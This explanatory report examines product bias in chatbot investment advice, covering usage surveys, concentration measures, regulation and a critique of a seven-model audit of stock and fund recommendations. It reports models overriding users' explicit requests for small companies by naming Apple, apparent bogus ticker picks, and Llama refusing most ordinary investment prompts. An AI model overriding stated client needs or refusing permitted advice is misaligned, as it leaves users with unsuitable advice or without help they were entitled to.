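# Do AI Chatbots Recommend Too Few Investments? Product Bias in Stocks, Funds, Cryptocurrencies, Savings and Portfolios

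## What product bias means and how it is measured

People ask general-purpose large language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude where to invest, although these models are not licensed financial advisers. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, gives an example of an ordinary user's prompt from research at the MIT Sloan School of Management. It opens "Where should I invest" and adds only that the user has 50 dollars to start with and can put in 25 more each month.

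That request mentions no company, fund or bank, and nothing about the person's age, debts or plans. Any names have to come from the model. A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time, and at each step it draws from a set of probabilities over what could come next, which it acquired by training on a very large body of text. Where the sentence needs the name of a fund, a few names can carry most of the probability while thousands of others carry almost none. (Many chatbots can also run a web search first, in which case the pages that come back shift the odds.)

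A bias of this kind hardly matters in one conversation, but it matters more when the same model answers millions of people. In the MIT research, Vanguard's products appeared in 6 percent of answers and those of iShares, another large fund brand, in 3.4 percent, although fewer than 0.4 percent of the prompts mentioned either company. Vanguard therefore appeared in answers at least fifteen times as often as in prompts, though 6 percent of answers does not amount to control of the fund market.

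Product bias is a model's systematic tendency to recommend particular investment products across different users and situations. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, the first large study of the subject, which audited seven models. A single recommendation of Apple is not evidence of bias, since Apple is a reasonable stock to own. If a model still recommends Apple after the user's budget, time horizon and risk tolerance and the state of the economy have all changed, that starts to look like bias. The term does not imply that the product is bad or that anyone paid for the mention. It is also separate from social bias, where a model treats people differently by gender or race.

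### How many people ask

Published figures run from 5 percent to about 80 percent, mostly because the surveys put different questions to different people.

The lowest numbers come from asking all adults about specific acts. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* surveyed 1,000 US adults in March 2026. A quarter had used AI for something to do with their finances, 11 percent had used it to research investment options, and 5 percent, or about fifty people, had made a specific investment after learning from it. Taha Choukhmane, one of the MIT researchers, told Vereckey that half of Americans say they use AI for financial advice. That is double Verasight's broadest figure, probably because the questions were worded differently.

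The share is higher, at about one in five, among Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year, according to a Gallup poll for the financial firm Edward Jones (Morga, 2026). The Commercial Record (2026) reports that the poll covered 5,075 adults aged 21 and over in March and April 2026, and that 73 percent of advice seekers relied on their own internet research and about a third went to a professional adviser. Only about three in ten adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise with money, and 3 percent had a great deal.

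In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 854 American investors who did not have a financial adviser and found that 14 percent used AI tools to learn about investment products or strategies. The figure was 25 percent for Gen Z and 4 percent for Baby Boomers. One in ten of the whole group gave AI as a reason for not having an adviser, though more cited other reasons, such as not having enough money to need one.

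British surveys show a similar spread. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, commissioned a survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026. According to the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 16 percent used AI for at least one personal finance task, but about a third of those who had shopped for or used investments in the past year had used AI to help. Of these AI users, 78 percent compared the answer with other sources and 18 percent followed the AI's suggestion (respondents could tick more than one box). These percentages come from a small group, because only 630 people in the whole survey had used AI while shopping for any financial product, including car insurance.

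Opinium's *AI and Investing*, a June 2026 survey with the Investment Association, found that 54 percent of 836 UK investors, and 78 percent of those aged 18 to 34, had used AI for investing information. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments, found the highest figure, with four in five of the less experienced respondents having used AI for help with investing. In the same group, 38 percent thought it was fine to make an investment decision based only on the AI's output.

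Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, found that 47 percent of 2,175 retail investors already used generative AI for financial information or decisions. These users mainly wanted help interpreting financial data and defining terms. The researchers recruited through an online survey platform and a brokerage app with its own AI assistant, and they warn that their respondents may be more comfortable with technology than most.

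The larger percentages overstate investors' exposure to product bias because they include people who ask questions that don't need a product name in reply, such as what a bond is. In the Opinium survey, only 11 percent of investors had used AI to generate ideas on what to invest in. That is still a lot of people, and the share is likely to grow because young and new investors use these tools most.

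### Products, asset classes and two kinds of concentration

An asset class is a family of investments of one kind. Zhi and colleagues tested four:

- stocks, each of which is a share in one company;
- mutual funds, which pool many people's money and buy a range of securities with it;
- cryptocurrencies;
- savings accounts.

They also asked for whole portfolios that divide the money between these classes.

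What counts as one product varies by asset class. For stocks it is the company, and for cryptocurrencies the coin. Zhi and colleagues grouped mutual funds by provider and savings products by bank, so all of Vanguard's funds count as a single product, whether they hold American shares or government bonds. This is sensible if the aim is to find out whether models favour big names, but it makes comparisons between classes rough, because there are far fewer fund companies than stocks.

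"Too few investments" can also mean two things. Concentration within a portfolio means that one client's money is in few holdings, and concentration across clients means that many clients receive the same products. Either can occur without the other. If an adviser gives each of 1,000 clients a single, different stock, every client is badly exposed to one company, but no two own the same thing. If the adviser instead gives all 1,000 the same twenty stocks in equal parts, each client is fairly well diversified, but the whole group gains and loses together, and if they buy on the same day, all their orders go to the same twenty stocks. Concentration within a portfolio mainly hurts the client, while concentration across clients can hurt the market and also hurts any client whom the shared recommendation does not suit.

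Recommending few products does not always mean recommending few holdings. An index fund holds all or most of the securities in a market index, a published list such as the S&P 500, which covers roughly 500 large American companies. Someone who buys one S&P 500 fund owns small stakes in hundreds of companies, while five technology stocks count as more products but are all hit by a bad month for technology.

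The standard formula for the risk of an equally weighted portfolio makes the point in numbers. If *n* stocks each have volatility σ (the typical size of their swings) and every pair has correlation ρ, then

$$\text{portfolio variance} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\right)$$

and the portfolio's volatility is the square root of that. Suppose technology stocks have a correlation of 0.6 with one another. Five of them together are then about 82 percent as volatile as one alone, so the four extra products bought very little safety. Suppose companies from all industries have an average correlation of 0.3. Five hundred of them are about 55 percent as volatile as one. The correlations here are round numbers for illustration, and a real index fund puts more money into bigger companies, so its spread is narrower than "500" suggests. The ranking would survive most realistic choices.

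A chatbot that told every user to buy one broad index fund would get the worst possible score on any count of products, even though many finance professors give roughly the same advice. When users of one AI assistant moved their money into index funds, a product count would have shown less variety. A product count can also overstate variety, because two S&P 500 funds from different providers count as two products but hold practically the same stocks.

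### Four measures

*Top share*, the simplest measure, is the percentage of recommended money, or of mentions, that goes to the most favoured product or few products. Money and mentions behave differently. If every answer lists four stocks, no stock can take more than 25 percent of mentions, even if it appears in every answer. A stock with a seemingly modest 20 percent of mentions would then be seen by four in five users.

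The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) takes every product into account. If product *i* receives share *s* of the total,

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Because the HHI squares each product's share, large shares count for much more than small ones. The index is 1 when one product has the entire share and 1/*n* when *n* products have equal shares. Its inverse is the effective number of equally weighted holdings, so an HHI of 0.25 is equivalent to four equal holdings, however many products are listed.

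An HHI is hard to interpret without knowing what its shares represent. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026), a study of portfolios that OpenAI's models drew up for invented clients, calculates the HHI within each portfolio. Its formula sums over asset classes, but the minimum it quotes, 0.05, is the HHI of twenty equal products. A portfolio split equally among ten stock funds has an HHI of 1 by asset class but 0.10 by product. One can also pool the recommendations to all clients and calculate a single HHI. An adviser who recommends a different single stock to each of 1,000 clients then has an HHI of 1 within every portfolio but 0.001 overall, while an adviser who recommends the same twenty stocks in equal amounts to every client has 0.05 on both measures.

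The pooled figure has a useful interpretation. If every client has the same amount to invest, it equals the average, over all pairs of clients, of

$$\sum_i w_{p,i}\,w_{q,i}$$

where *w* is the weight of product *i* in the portfolios of clients *p* and *q*. The average includes each client's pairing with himself or herself, but with a thousand clients those pairings are one in a thousand. Practically all of a pooled HHI therefore comes from different people holding the same thing.

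The *Gini index* comes from the study of income inequality, and it is the main measure in the audit by Zhi and colleagues. Sort the *n* products in ascending order, from the least to the most often recommended. Let *x* be the number of recommendations for the product at rank *i*, and *T* the total for all the products together:

$$G = \frac{1}{n\,T}\sum_i x_i\,(2i-n-1)$$

Products in the lower half of the ranking get a negative multiplier, and those in the upper half get a positive one. If all the counts are equal, the two halves cancel and the index is 0. If only one product has a nonzero count, the index is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which approaches 1 as the list grows.

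The Gini index can be misleading because it depends on *n*, the number of different products named. If a model names ten products 100 times each, the Gini index is 0 because every product has the same count, and the HHI is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. If the model also names 90 other products once each, the total rises from 1,000 mentions to 1,090. In the Gini formula, the 90 rare products contribute −900 and the ten common ones +90,000. Dividing the sum, 89,100, by 100 × 1,090 gives a Gini index of about 0.82.

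| | Ten products, 100 mentions each | The same, plus 90 products with one mention each |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0 | about 0.82 |
| HHI | 0.10 | about 0.084 |
| Effective number of products | 10 | about 12 |
| Top share (one product) | 10% | about 9.2% |
| Share of the ten common products | 100% | about 92% |

The model has become slightly more varied. HHI and top share correctly fall a little, and a user's chance of seeing one of the ten common products drops from 100 to 92 percent. But the Gini index rises from zero, which means perfect equality, to a level that would be extremely high for a country's incomes.

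The Gini index can change greatly depending on which products are listed. If we add to the ten equal products another 990 that the model could have named but never did, the index becomes 0.99, though the recommendations are the same. If a model only ever names one stock and the list includes only products that appeared, *n* is 1 and the index is 0, which normally indicates perfect equality, even though the recommendations are as concentrated as possible.

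The Gini index depends heavily on how many rarely named products are counted. Zhi and colleagues define *n* as the number of distinct products that appeared in the responses, which excludes products the models never mentioned but includes those mentioned only once. Under that definition, a high value can come from a strong favourite or from a long tail of products named once behind a fairly broad group of frequently named ones. A top share or an HHI is needed to distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, comparing the Gini index of two models is risky if one has a much longer tail.

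*Weighted Jaccard similarity* is the only one of the four that compares two clients directly. Ross and Lo use it to measure how personal the advice is. For portfolios *p* and *q*,

$$J(p,q) = \frac{\sum_i \min(w_{p,i},\,w_{q,i})}{\sum_i \max(w_{p,i},\,w_{q,i})}$$

For example, one client might have 60 percent in a stock fund and 40 percent in a bond fund, while another has 40 percent in each of the same two funds and 20 percent in a savings account. For each product, we compare the two clients' weights. The smaller weights add up to 80 percent and the larger ones to 120 percent, so the similarity is 80/120, or about 0.67. The score ranges from 0 for portfolios with nothing in common to 1 for identical portfolios.

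When two clients' portfolios partly overlap, their similarity *J* is lower than the fraction of money they hold in common. If *m* is that fraction, 0.8 in this example, then *J* = *m*/(2 − *m*). A similarity of one third therefore means that half of the money is in the same products.

All four measures use product names and ignore what the products contain. Two clients whose funds track the same index but come from different providers have a weighted Jaccard similarity of 0, even though their savings will rise and fall almost identically.

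### Biased compared with what?

Measuring bias from these numbers requires a neutral recommendation to compare them with. There are at least three possible definitions of neutral, and they lead to very different conclusions about the largest companies.

Under **equal exposure**, every product should receive the same share of the money, so Apple and Nvidia should get no more than the smallest company on the list. This standard is implicit in a Gini index of 0. Qwen-Plus, one of the models in the audit, named 286 different stocks and allocated 31.57 percent of its recommended stock money to Apple, about 90 times the equal share of 0.35 percent.

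Equal exposure makes little sense as a rule for investing. A hundred million dollars is a tiny fraction of Apple's value but half the value of a company worth $200 million. If millions of people followed the rule, their money would push up the prices of small companies for reasons unrelated to the businesses. The idea comes from research on recommender systems for things like films and music, where giving each provider a fair chance of being seen is a reasonable goal. It may still be of some interest for savings accounts, where a small bank with a good rate has a decent case for being mentioned.

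**Market weights** give each company its share of the market's total value. Standard index funds already invest this way, and it is the only allocation that all investors could hold at once. Money invested in these proportions favours no company over another. The natural measure of bias is a company's recommended share divided by its market weight, with 1 as neutral.

Apple's exact market weight isn't needed to conclude that Qwen-Plus favors it, because a share of 31.57 percent would be neutral only if Apple made up nearly a third of the whole market's value. If a very large company has a weight of 7 percent, used here as a round figure, someone with 10,000 dollars in a matching index fund has 700 dollars in that company. A recommendation to put in 3,157 dollars is about four and a half times as much. The ratio can also fall below 1, as it would if Nvidia had a weight of 7 percent and a model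 never named it. That model would be biased against Nvidia, but a comparison with equal exposure would barely detect the bias, because one missing company among hundreds hardly changes the average.

A company's weight in an index changes with share prices every trading day, so the right comparison uses the weights from the date on which the model gave its answers. The weight also depends on the index. An American technology company, for example, has a smaller weight in a world index than in an American one, and a larger weight in an index of technology firms.

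There is a more basic difficulty with short lists. A user who asks for five stocks cannot get the market. Suppose a model names the five largest companies, each with 5 percent of the index, and splits the money evenly. Each gets 20 percent, four times its weight, with no favouritism beyond a preference for size. Part of any excess over market weight is thus simply the price of a short answer. What a short answer does not explain is why everybody gets the same one. A model could give each client a single stock, drawn at random with odds equal to market weights, and over many clients its recommendations would match the market almost exactly. (Each client would then have a terrible portfolio, of course.)

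**Suitability** depends on the client, so no single share of Apple or Nvidia is right for everyone. Someone who needs the money next year for a house deposit should probably hold neither. An Nvidia engineer paid partly in Nvidia shares should most likely hold less than the market weight in the company, because her job and savings already depend on it. A thirty-year-old saving for retirement might reasonably own both companies through a broad index fund, at whatever weight the fund gives them, and a chatbot could recommend that fund without naming either.

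Suitability is the most sensible of the three baselines and the hardest to apply. Totals alone can't show whether recommendations are suitable, so researchers have to vary the client and check whether the recommendation changes in the right way. Zhi and colleagues left the investor's age and occupation out of their prompts to keep social bias out of the results, which largely rules out judging suitability from their data. Ross and Lo do vary the client. They don't assume that any one portfolio is correct, since reasonable advisers disagree, but they argue that the choice of portfolio should not depend almost entirely on a single fact about the client.

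Ross and Lo also write that suitable advice should produce both low HHI and low Jaccard similarity. But high similarity counts against a model only to the extent that the clients differ. Two people with the same needs should receive the same portfolio, and an adviser who gave them different ones for the sake of variety would serve at least one of them worse. Ross and Lo designed their clients to differ, so this qualification matters less for their study than for one that applies the same rule to real, fairly similar savers.

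### What suitability asks of an adviser, and whether it binds a chatbot

In the United States, the duty depends on who gives the advice. According to the law firm Troutman, a registered investment adviser's duty of care requires advice that is in the client's best interest and based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and a reasonable investigation of the investments. The adviser also owes a duty of loyalty. Brokers must follow a rule called Regulation Best Interest. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) explains that this rule imposes obligations to disclose information, exercise care and handle conflicts of interest. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has said that existing obligations apply fully when a broker uses generative AI.

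Ross and Lo translate the standard into five facts about the client: risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and liquidity needs (how soon the client may want the cash back). No single fact is enough. The user with 50 dollars and 25 a month supplied none of them, so a human adviser would have to ask before naming a fund.

It is less clear whether any of this applies to a general-purpose chat model. Debevoise says that an AI tool that gives investment advice could trigger the registration rules for advisers. Andrew Lo, in IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*, says that AI already has the financial knowledge to replace human advisers but has no legal obligation to act in the client's interest.

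In its March 2026 perimeter report, which sets out what it does and does not regulate, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority states that people who use general-purpose models are not receiving regulated advice. They have no access to the Financial Ombudsman, which settles complaints against firms, or to the state-backed compensation scheme. A model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice likely falls under the rules. The same underlying model could therefore be inside or outside the rules, depending on how a company presents it.

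Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this position deserves serious scrutiny. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, did not recommend extending the rules now, but asked for a short review, within three to six months, of the effect of general-purpose models that operate outside them. So far the FCA has preferred warnings to new law. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA's Jessica Rusu asked AI providers on 19 October for clear and consistent disclaimers, without setting a deadline. Three days later, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) quoted Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments,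 as saying the regulator would not press for legislation.

Disclaimers need to correct common misunderstandings about consumer protection. In the FCA's survey of young investors, 44 percent wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. The larger FCA survey asked what a person could do if investment advice from a tool like ChatGPT went wrong, and only 40 percent knew that no formal route exists. In that survey, 21 percent of all consumers picked a remedy that is not available, compared with 41 percent of those who already use AI for their finances.

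## The seven-model audit: design and results for stocks

Much of what researchers know about product bias comes from an audit that Zhi and colleagues published in March 2025. They generated 16,200 prompts with an automated pipeline and put each one to seven models five times, for a total of 567,000 responses. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o (OpenAI), Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), Qwen-Plus (Alibaba) and DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek). They queried the models through APIs, the interfaces that programmers use, with default settings and no web search.

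### Building the prompts

Each prompt describes an investor by some combination of five attributes:

- budget, in five steps from 10,000 to 50,000 dollars, a range around the 32,000 dollars that Zhi and colleagues took as a typical American household's holding of stocks and funds;
- investment term, from less than one year to more than ten;
- risk tolerance, either risk-averse or risk-neutral;
- market environment, which can be expansion, crisis, recession or recovery;
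- category, which for stocks combines company size (large, medium or small) with the book-to-market ratio (high, medium or low).

The book-to-market ratio compares a company's value in its own accounts with its price on the stock market, so a high ratio means the shares look cheap. None of the invented investors wants to take large risks, which probably reduces the amount that goes to volatile stocks.

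A prompt may leave out attributes. One published example gives only the market environment and the category. It assigns the model the role of a recommender system and describes an expanding economy and a user who tends to invest in large companies with a high book-to-market ratio. The requested output is a stock plan sorted by strength of recommendation, with the instruction "Only output the stock code and corresponding investment amount, no explanation".

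If each attribute can be absent or take any of its values, budget, term, risk and environment give 6 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 450 combinations. This matches the number of portfolio prompts, which have no category. With nine different stock categories and the option of leaving the category out, there should be 4,500 stock prompts, or 4,950 if the pipeline also ran the one category that the list of settings repeats. In this design, only one stock prompt in six lacks a budget, and about six in ten ask for medium-sized or small companies.

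### Turning answers into shares

Zhi and colleagues first removed refusals, which they found by searching for words such as "cannot" and "sorry". They then merged aliases, because some answers gave a company's name instead of the code the prompt had asked for, and some companies have more than one code. They used CRSP, a historical database of US securities, to merge these aliases and to remove codes that the models had invented. Models presumably invent codes more often for obscure companies than for well-known ones, so the clean-up may tilt the remaining picks slightly towards well-known ones.

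When the prompt gave a budget, the researchers calculated what fraction of it went to each stock, so that an investor with 50,000 dollars counted no more than one with 10,000. When there was no budget, they converted the ranking into amounts, with higher-ranked stocks receiving more. This rule is a bit arbitrary, since a model may recommend its first and second stocks almost equally strongly. But it applies to only about a sixth of the stock answers, and no sensible choice of weights would change the totals much.

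Zhi and colleagues also counted mentions. The two counts don't always match because models sometimes list a stock but assign it zero dollars. They suspect that such products often appear in writing about investment, but with warnings.

### What the models recommended

For stocks, the Gini index across the seven models ranges from 0.91 to 0.98 by amount and from 0.90 to 0.97 by mentions. By this index, all seven models' recommendations are extremely concentrated, and to a similar degree. However, the index depends heavily on rarely named products, and the models differ far more on the other measures.

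| Model | Different stocks named | Picks per answer | Two largest shares of the money | Effective number of stocks | Most-named stock, and share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 865 | 2.3 | Apple 26.3%, BSJF 21.5% | 6 | Apple, 51% |
| GPT-4o | 1,170 | 3.5 | Microsoft 26.9%, Apple 23.5% | 7 | Microsoft, 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 278 | 4.1 | VOO 15.5%, Apple 14.0% | 11–12 | Microsoft, 54% |
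| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,961 | 6.4 | Apple 12.6%, Microsoft 8.1% | 23–28 | Apple, 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,023 | 9.0 | Microsoft 16.5%, Procter & Gamble 9.5% | 15–17 | Microsoft, 79% |
| Qwen-Plus | 286 | 4.2 | Apple 31.6%, Microsoft 15.4% | 7 | Apple, 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,738 | 4.6 | Apple 19.0%, Microsoft 14.3% | 12 | Apple, 62% |

The effective number is the inverse of the HHI, calculated here from each model's ten largest shares. It is given as a range where the result could depend on how the remaining money is split among smaller picks.

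The last column converts the share of mentions into the share of answers, as Zhi and colleagues did for GPT-4o. At an average of 3.54 stocks per answer, a stock named once in every answer would account for 1/3.54, or 28.25 percent, of all mentions. Microsoft accounted for 23.34 percent, so it appeared in 82.6 percent of answers, provided no answer listed it twice. The same calculation works for the other models.

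The Gini index differs little between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although their recommendations differ in a way that would matter to an investor. Their Gini values by amount are 0.96 and 0.91. GPT-4o put 50.4 percent of the money into Microsoft and Apple, while Claude put 20.7 percent into the same two companies, which were its top two picks. Out of an average 10,000 dollars, that is 5,040 dollars for GPT-4o and 2,070 for Claude. GPT-4o's recommendations were about as concentrated as a portfolio of seven equal holdings, and Claude's were about as concentrated as one with between 23 and 28.

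However, Claude named Apple in about half its answers. Llama gave the longest lists, about nine stocks each, so no company received more than a sixth of the money, but Microsoft was in nearly four of every five lists. Llama's long lists reduced concentration within each portfolio much more than concentration across clients.

Apple and Microsoft are the obvious favourites, but the pattern extends beyond technology to older consumer companies. Johnson & Johnson is among the ten largest recipients of money for all seven models, and Procter & Gamble for six. These are household names, and most have been large for decades.

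VOO, one of the favourites, is Vanguard's S&P 500 fund rather than a company. It received the largest share of Gemini's "stock" money, along with 9.2 percent of DeepSeek's and 4.6 percent of Qwen's. For a cautious investor with a long horizon, the fund is probably a better choice than anything else on the list.

Two of the written conclusions are slightly wrong, though neither error changes the overall results. Zhi and colleagues write that Microsoft is always among the top three by investment, but for GPT-3.5 it is third by mentions and fourth by investment, behind Apple, BSJF and Google's parent company. They also write that Llama shows no preference for Apple, but Apple is eighth on Llama's list with 3 percent of the money, about thirty times an equal share among the 1,023 stocks Llama named.

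A third conclusion, that different models tend to recommend distinct products, is more doubtful. Zhi and colleagues inferred it from the overlap between the models' lists of products, which for stocks was at most 0.39 (between Claude and DeepSeek). The long tails of those lists do differ, but this is hardly true of where the money goes. GPT-4o and Qwen-Plus can't have a high overlap by name, since one named 1,170 stocks and the other 286. But if we take the smaller of their two shares for each stock in both top tens and add these up, their recommendations match for at least 58 percent of the money, so someone who asked both would have received mostly the same advice.

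### Two codes that look like errors

GPT-3.5 allocated 21.5 percent of the money to BSJF and 6.1 percent to GHI. Both are unexpected favourites, and Zhi and colleagues don't explain either choice.

McGinness (2011), in a filing letter for the stock exchange NYSE Arca, gives BSJF as the code of the Guggenheim BulletShares 2015 High Yield Corporate Bond ETF. An ETF is a fund, not a stock, although its shares trade on an exchange as stocks do. This one held risky company bonds that came due in 2015. According to *Daily ETF Watch* (2016), it left the exchange on 31 December 2015, so nobody could have bought it at the time of the audit.

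BSJF probably appears in the results because some common phrase in GPT-3.5's answers matched its code by accident when the researchers merged aliases. BSJF had 9.49 percent of GPT-3.5's mentions, which at 2.29 picks per answer puts it in about 22 percent of answers. It also had about 22 percent of the money, so it must have received practically the whole budget wherever it appeared, even though GPT-3.5 usually divided the money among two or three stocks. It is hard to believe that the model recommended putting everything into a defunct bond fund in a fifth of its answers. A check for invented codes would not have caught this, because CRSP keeps records of securities that no longer trade.

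GHI is a real ticker. Greystone (2022) announced that its affiliate Greystone Housing Impact Investors, a partnership that invests in bonds for affordable housing, had begun trading under its new name and the ticker GHI on 5 December 2022. This is an odd investment for a chatbot to favour. GHI is also three consecutive letters of the alphabet, so GPT-3.5 may have written it as a placeholder for "some stock", though this is only a guess.

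If both codes are errors, Apple's share of GPT-3.5's remaining money rises from 26 to 36 percent, which would make the model look more biased towards Apple than Zhi and colleagues reported. Google's parent would rank second. Either way, the GPT-3.5 column is the least reliable of the seven.

### Does the investor's situation change anything?

To test whether the attributes affect product bias, Zhi and colleagues calculated a Gini index for each value of an attribute, such as each of the five budgets, and then took the standard deviation of those indices. For stocks, the standard deviation was 0.01 for budget and term, 0.02 for risk tolerance and market environment, and 0.08 for category. They conclude that only category makes much difference.

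This is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the degree of concentration stays about the same, but a Gini index doesn't measure which products are recommended most. Suppose a model recommended only utilities to risk-averse investors and only chip makers to risk-neutral ones, with equally lopsided shares in each group. The index would be identical for both groups and the standard deviation would be zero, even though the advice had changed completely.

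The share of answers is a better test. About six in ten stock prompts asked for medium-sized or small companies, and Apple is neither. Qwen-Plus is the cleanest case because it refused only ten stock prompts. Apple was in 81 percent of its answers. Even if Qwen named Apple in every answer to the other prompts, which make up at most 40 percent of the total, the remaining 41 points must come from requests for smaller companies. So Qwen would have named Apple in at least two in three answers to those requests. The true figure could be lower if the clean-up removed many of these answers because every code in them was invented, but it would have to remove a great many.

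That is worse than favouring big names when the user has expressed no view, because the model overrode an explicit request. Doing so clearly fails the suitability standard.

Models scored worse on the audit's measures when they did follow the request. A model that names genuinely small companies when asked for them adds dozens of rarely named products to its list, which raises the Gini index. Claude named 2,961 different stocks, more than ten times as many as Gemini or Qwen, perhaps partly because it followed such requests more closely.

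### What the prompts rule out

A real conversation differs from the audit in several ways, and they don't all push the results in the same direction.

The most important restriction is the ban on explanation. A model under this instruction can't ask how soon the client needs the money or whether there are debts to pay off first. It also can't say that a single stock is a poor idea for most people, or that the stocks it names are only examples. The ban also stops a model from working through the problem in writing before it answers. These limits probably favour the names a model produces most readily, so the audit may well overstate how concentrated recommendations would be in a normal chat. But the instruction set no limit on the number of stocks, so it didn't force the models to give short lists, which ranged from about two stocks for GPT-3.5 to nine for Llama.

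The effect of leaving out web search is harder to guess. Search could bring in less familiar companies, or it could lead every client to the same few popular articles. Ross and Lo found that the later GPT-5.4 models' portfolios were better diversified with search, but also more alike across clients, so we can't assume that adding search would fix the problem.

The wording of a question also affects which stocks the models recommend. Chon, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Multifaceted variability in LLM-driven stock recommendations*, tested ChatGPT and Claude through their APIs and found statistically significant variation in the picks when they repeated a query, rephrased it, or changed the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions. Zhi and colleagues dealt with variation between repeated queries by asking every question five times. But their prompts all came from the same kind of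 template, so a differently worded question would give a somewhat different figure from, for example, their 26.9 percent for Microsoft. Chon and colleagues suggest that users can get more consistent advice by keeping only the stocks that recur across repeated and rephrased queries. If many people did this, however, their portfolios would presumably become even more similar.

### Refusals

The models also refused at very different rates. Llama refused 51,487 times across all asset classes, more than six in ten of its responses, while DeepSeek refused once. On stocks alone, Llama refused 20,165 times, between 81 and 90 percent of the prompts, depending on whether the repeated category was run. GPT-4o and Gemini each refused about one stock request in five, and the other four models refused almost none.

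Llama's row in the table is therefore based on a few thousand answers, compared with more than 22,000 for DeepSeek. More importantly, the prompts Llama answered may not be typical. If it tended to refuse requests for risky small companies and answer those for large ones, its lists would be full of Microsoft and Procter & Gamble for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts that all seven models answered.

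Refusals also mean that fewer users see a stock than the percentages suggest. Microsoft appeared in 79 percent of Llama's lists, but Llama gave a list to at most one in five users who asked, so only about 15 percent or fewer of all who asked saw Microsoft recommended. For GPT-4o, the same adjustment lowers the figure from 83 to about 65 percent.

### Against the market

Zhi and colleagues don't compare their results with market weights. Voronoi's *The 10 Largest S&P 500 Stocks in 2025* puts Apple at 6.52 percent of the index and Microsoft at 6.17 percent, or 12.7 percent together. GPT-4o's 50.4 percent is about four times that, and Claude's 20.7 percent is about 1.6 times. These ratios are approximate because the weights may not come from the same weeks as the audit.

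The stock market is also concentrated. S&P Global's *In the Shadows of Giants* reports that the ten largest companies made up almost 40 percent of the S&P 500 by mid-2025, the highest concentration since the mid-1960s. Claude's top ten products received 49 percent of the money it allocated to stocks, which is not far above the index's figure, although some of the companies were different. GPT-4o's top ten received 80 percent.

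The models didn't simply favour the biggest companies, since most of them underweighted Nvidia relative to the S&P 500. Nvidia made up 5.72 percent of the index, but GPT-4o and Qwen-Plus gave it less than 3 percent and Claude less than 2. For GPT-3.5, Llama and DeepSeek, it didn't reach the top ten by amount. Only Gemini, at 6.2 percent, was close to neutral. The reason may be that Nvidia grew enormously in a short time, and a model trained on years of older text would be slow to reflect that growth.

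But the S&P 500 is too lenient a benchmark for these prompts, because most of them asked for something other than large companies. If a model had followed those requests and otherwise invested in proportion to market weights, Apple and Microsoft would have received at most 40 percent of 12.7 percent, or about 5 percent of the money. By that standard, even Claude, which answered all but one of the stock prompts, gave them about four times too much. The models therefore still over-recommend a few famous companies when measured against a fairer baseline, and GPT-4o and Qwen-Plus do so by a wide margin.

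### How well the results have aged

Newer generations have replaced all seven models. The version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that Zhi and colleagues used was already old when the audit appeared. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with current models or a direct replication with the old ones, so the percentages are best read as a record of how chatbots behaved around the start of 2025.

Some evidence suggests that the underlying tendency outlasted these versions. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025), a controlled test of six models, found a statistically significant lean towards larger companies in DeepSeek-V3 and in Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which succeeded three of the other models in the audit.

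## Funds, cryptocurrencies and savings accounts compared with stocks

Zhi and colleagues gave the seven models the same kind of prompts for mutual funds, cryptocurrencies and savings accounts. The results for stocks are a poor guide to the results for these other products. In a model's recommendations, a single company received as much as nine tenths of the money for funds, while no bank received more than about a sixth of the money for savings accounts.

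### Mutual funds

Vanguard received the largest share of the fund money from all seven models. That share was 24 percent for Llama, between 36 and 49 percent for Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-3.5, 59 percent for GPT-4o and 90 percent for Gemini. (The audit's text gives Gemini's figure as 92.80 percent, but that is Vanguard's share of mentions.) Fidelity came second with five of the models. Smaller companies got very little. GPT-3.5 named 40 fund companies but put 97 percent of the money into Vanguard, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price.

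The audit counts all of a company's funds as one product, so these percentages don't show how many different funds a client received. Gemini's answers contained 2.72 funds on average, and nearly 93 percent of the mentions were of Vanguard, so a typical answer consisted only of two or three Vanguard funds. Those could be an American fund and an international one, which would complement each other, or two American funds with much the same holdings. The published tables don't show which.

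Vanguard is a better answer to the fund prompts than Apple was to the stock prompts. Most of the fund prompts asked for funds that invest in companies of a particular size and book-to-market ratio. Apple doesn't fit a request for a small company, but Vanguard sells funds that hold small companies. Vanguard is also the largest mutual fund company in the United States, so its share of neutral, market-weighted recommendations would be large too, though far below 90 percent.

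Llama's 24 percent for Vanguard calls for caution because it comes from only about 830 answers. The audit's totals imply that each model received 24,750 fund requests, and Llama refused 23,917 of them. We don't know why it answered the rest. Without Llama, the range for Vanguard starts at 36.5 percent.

### Cryptocurrencies

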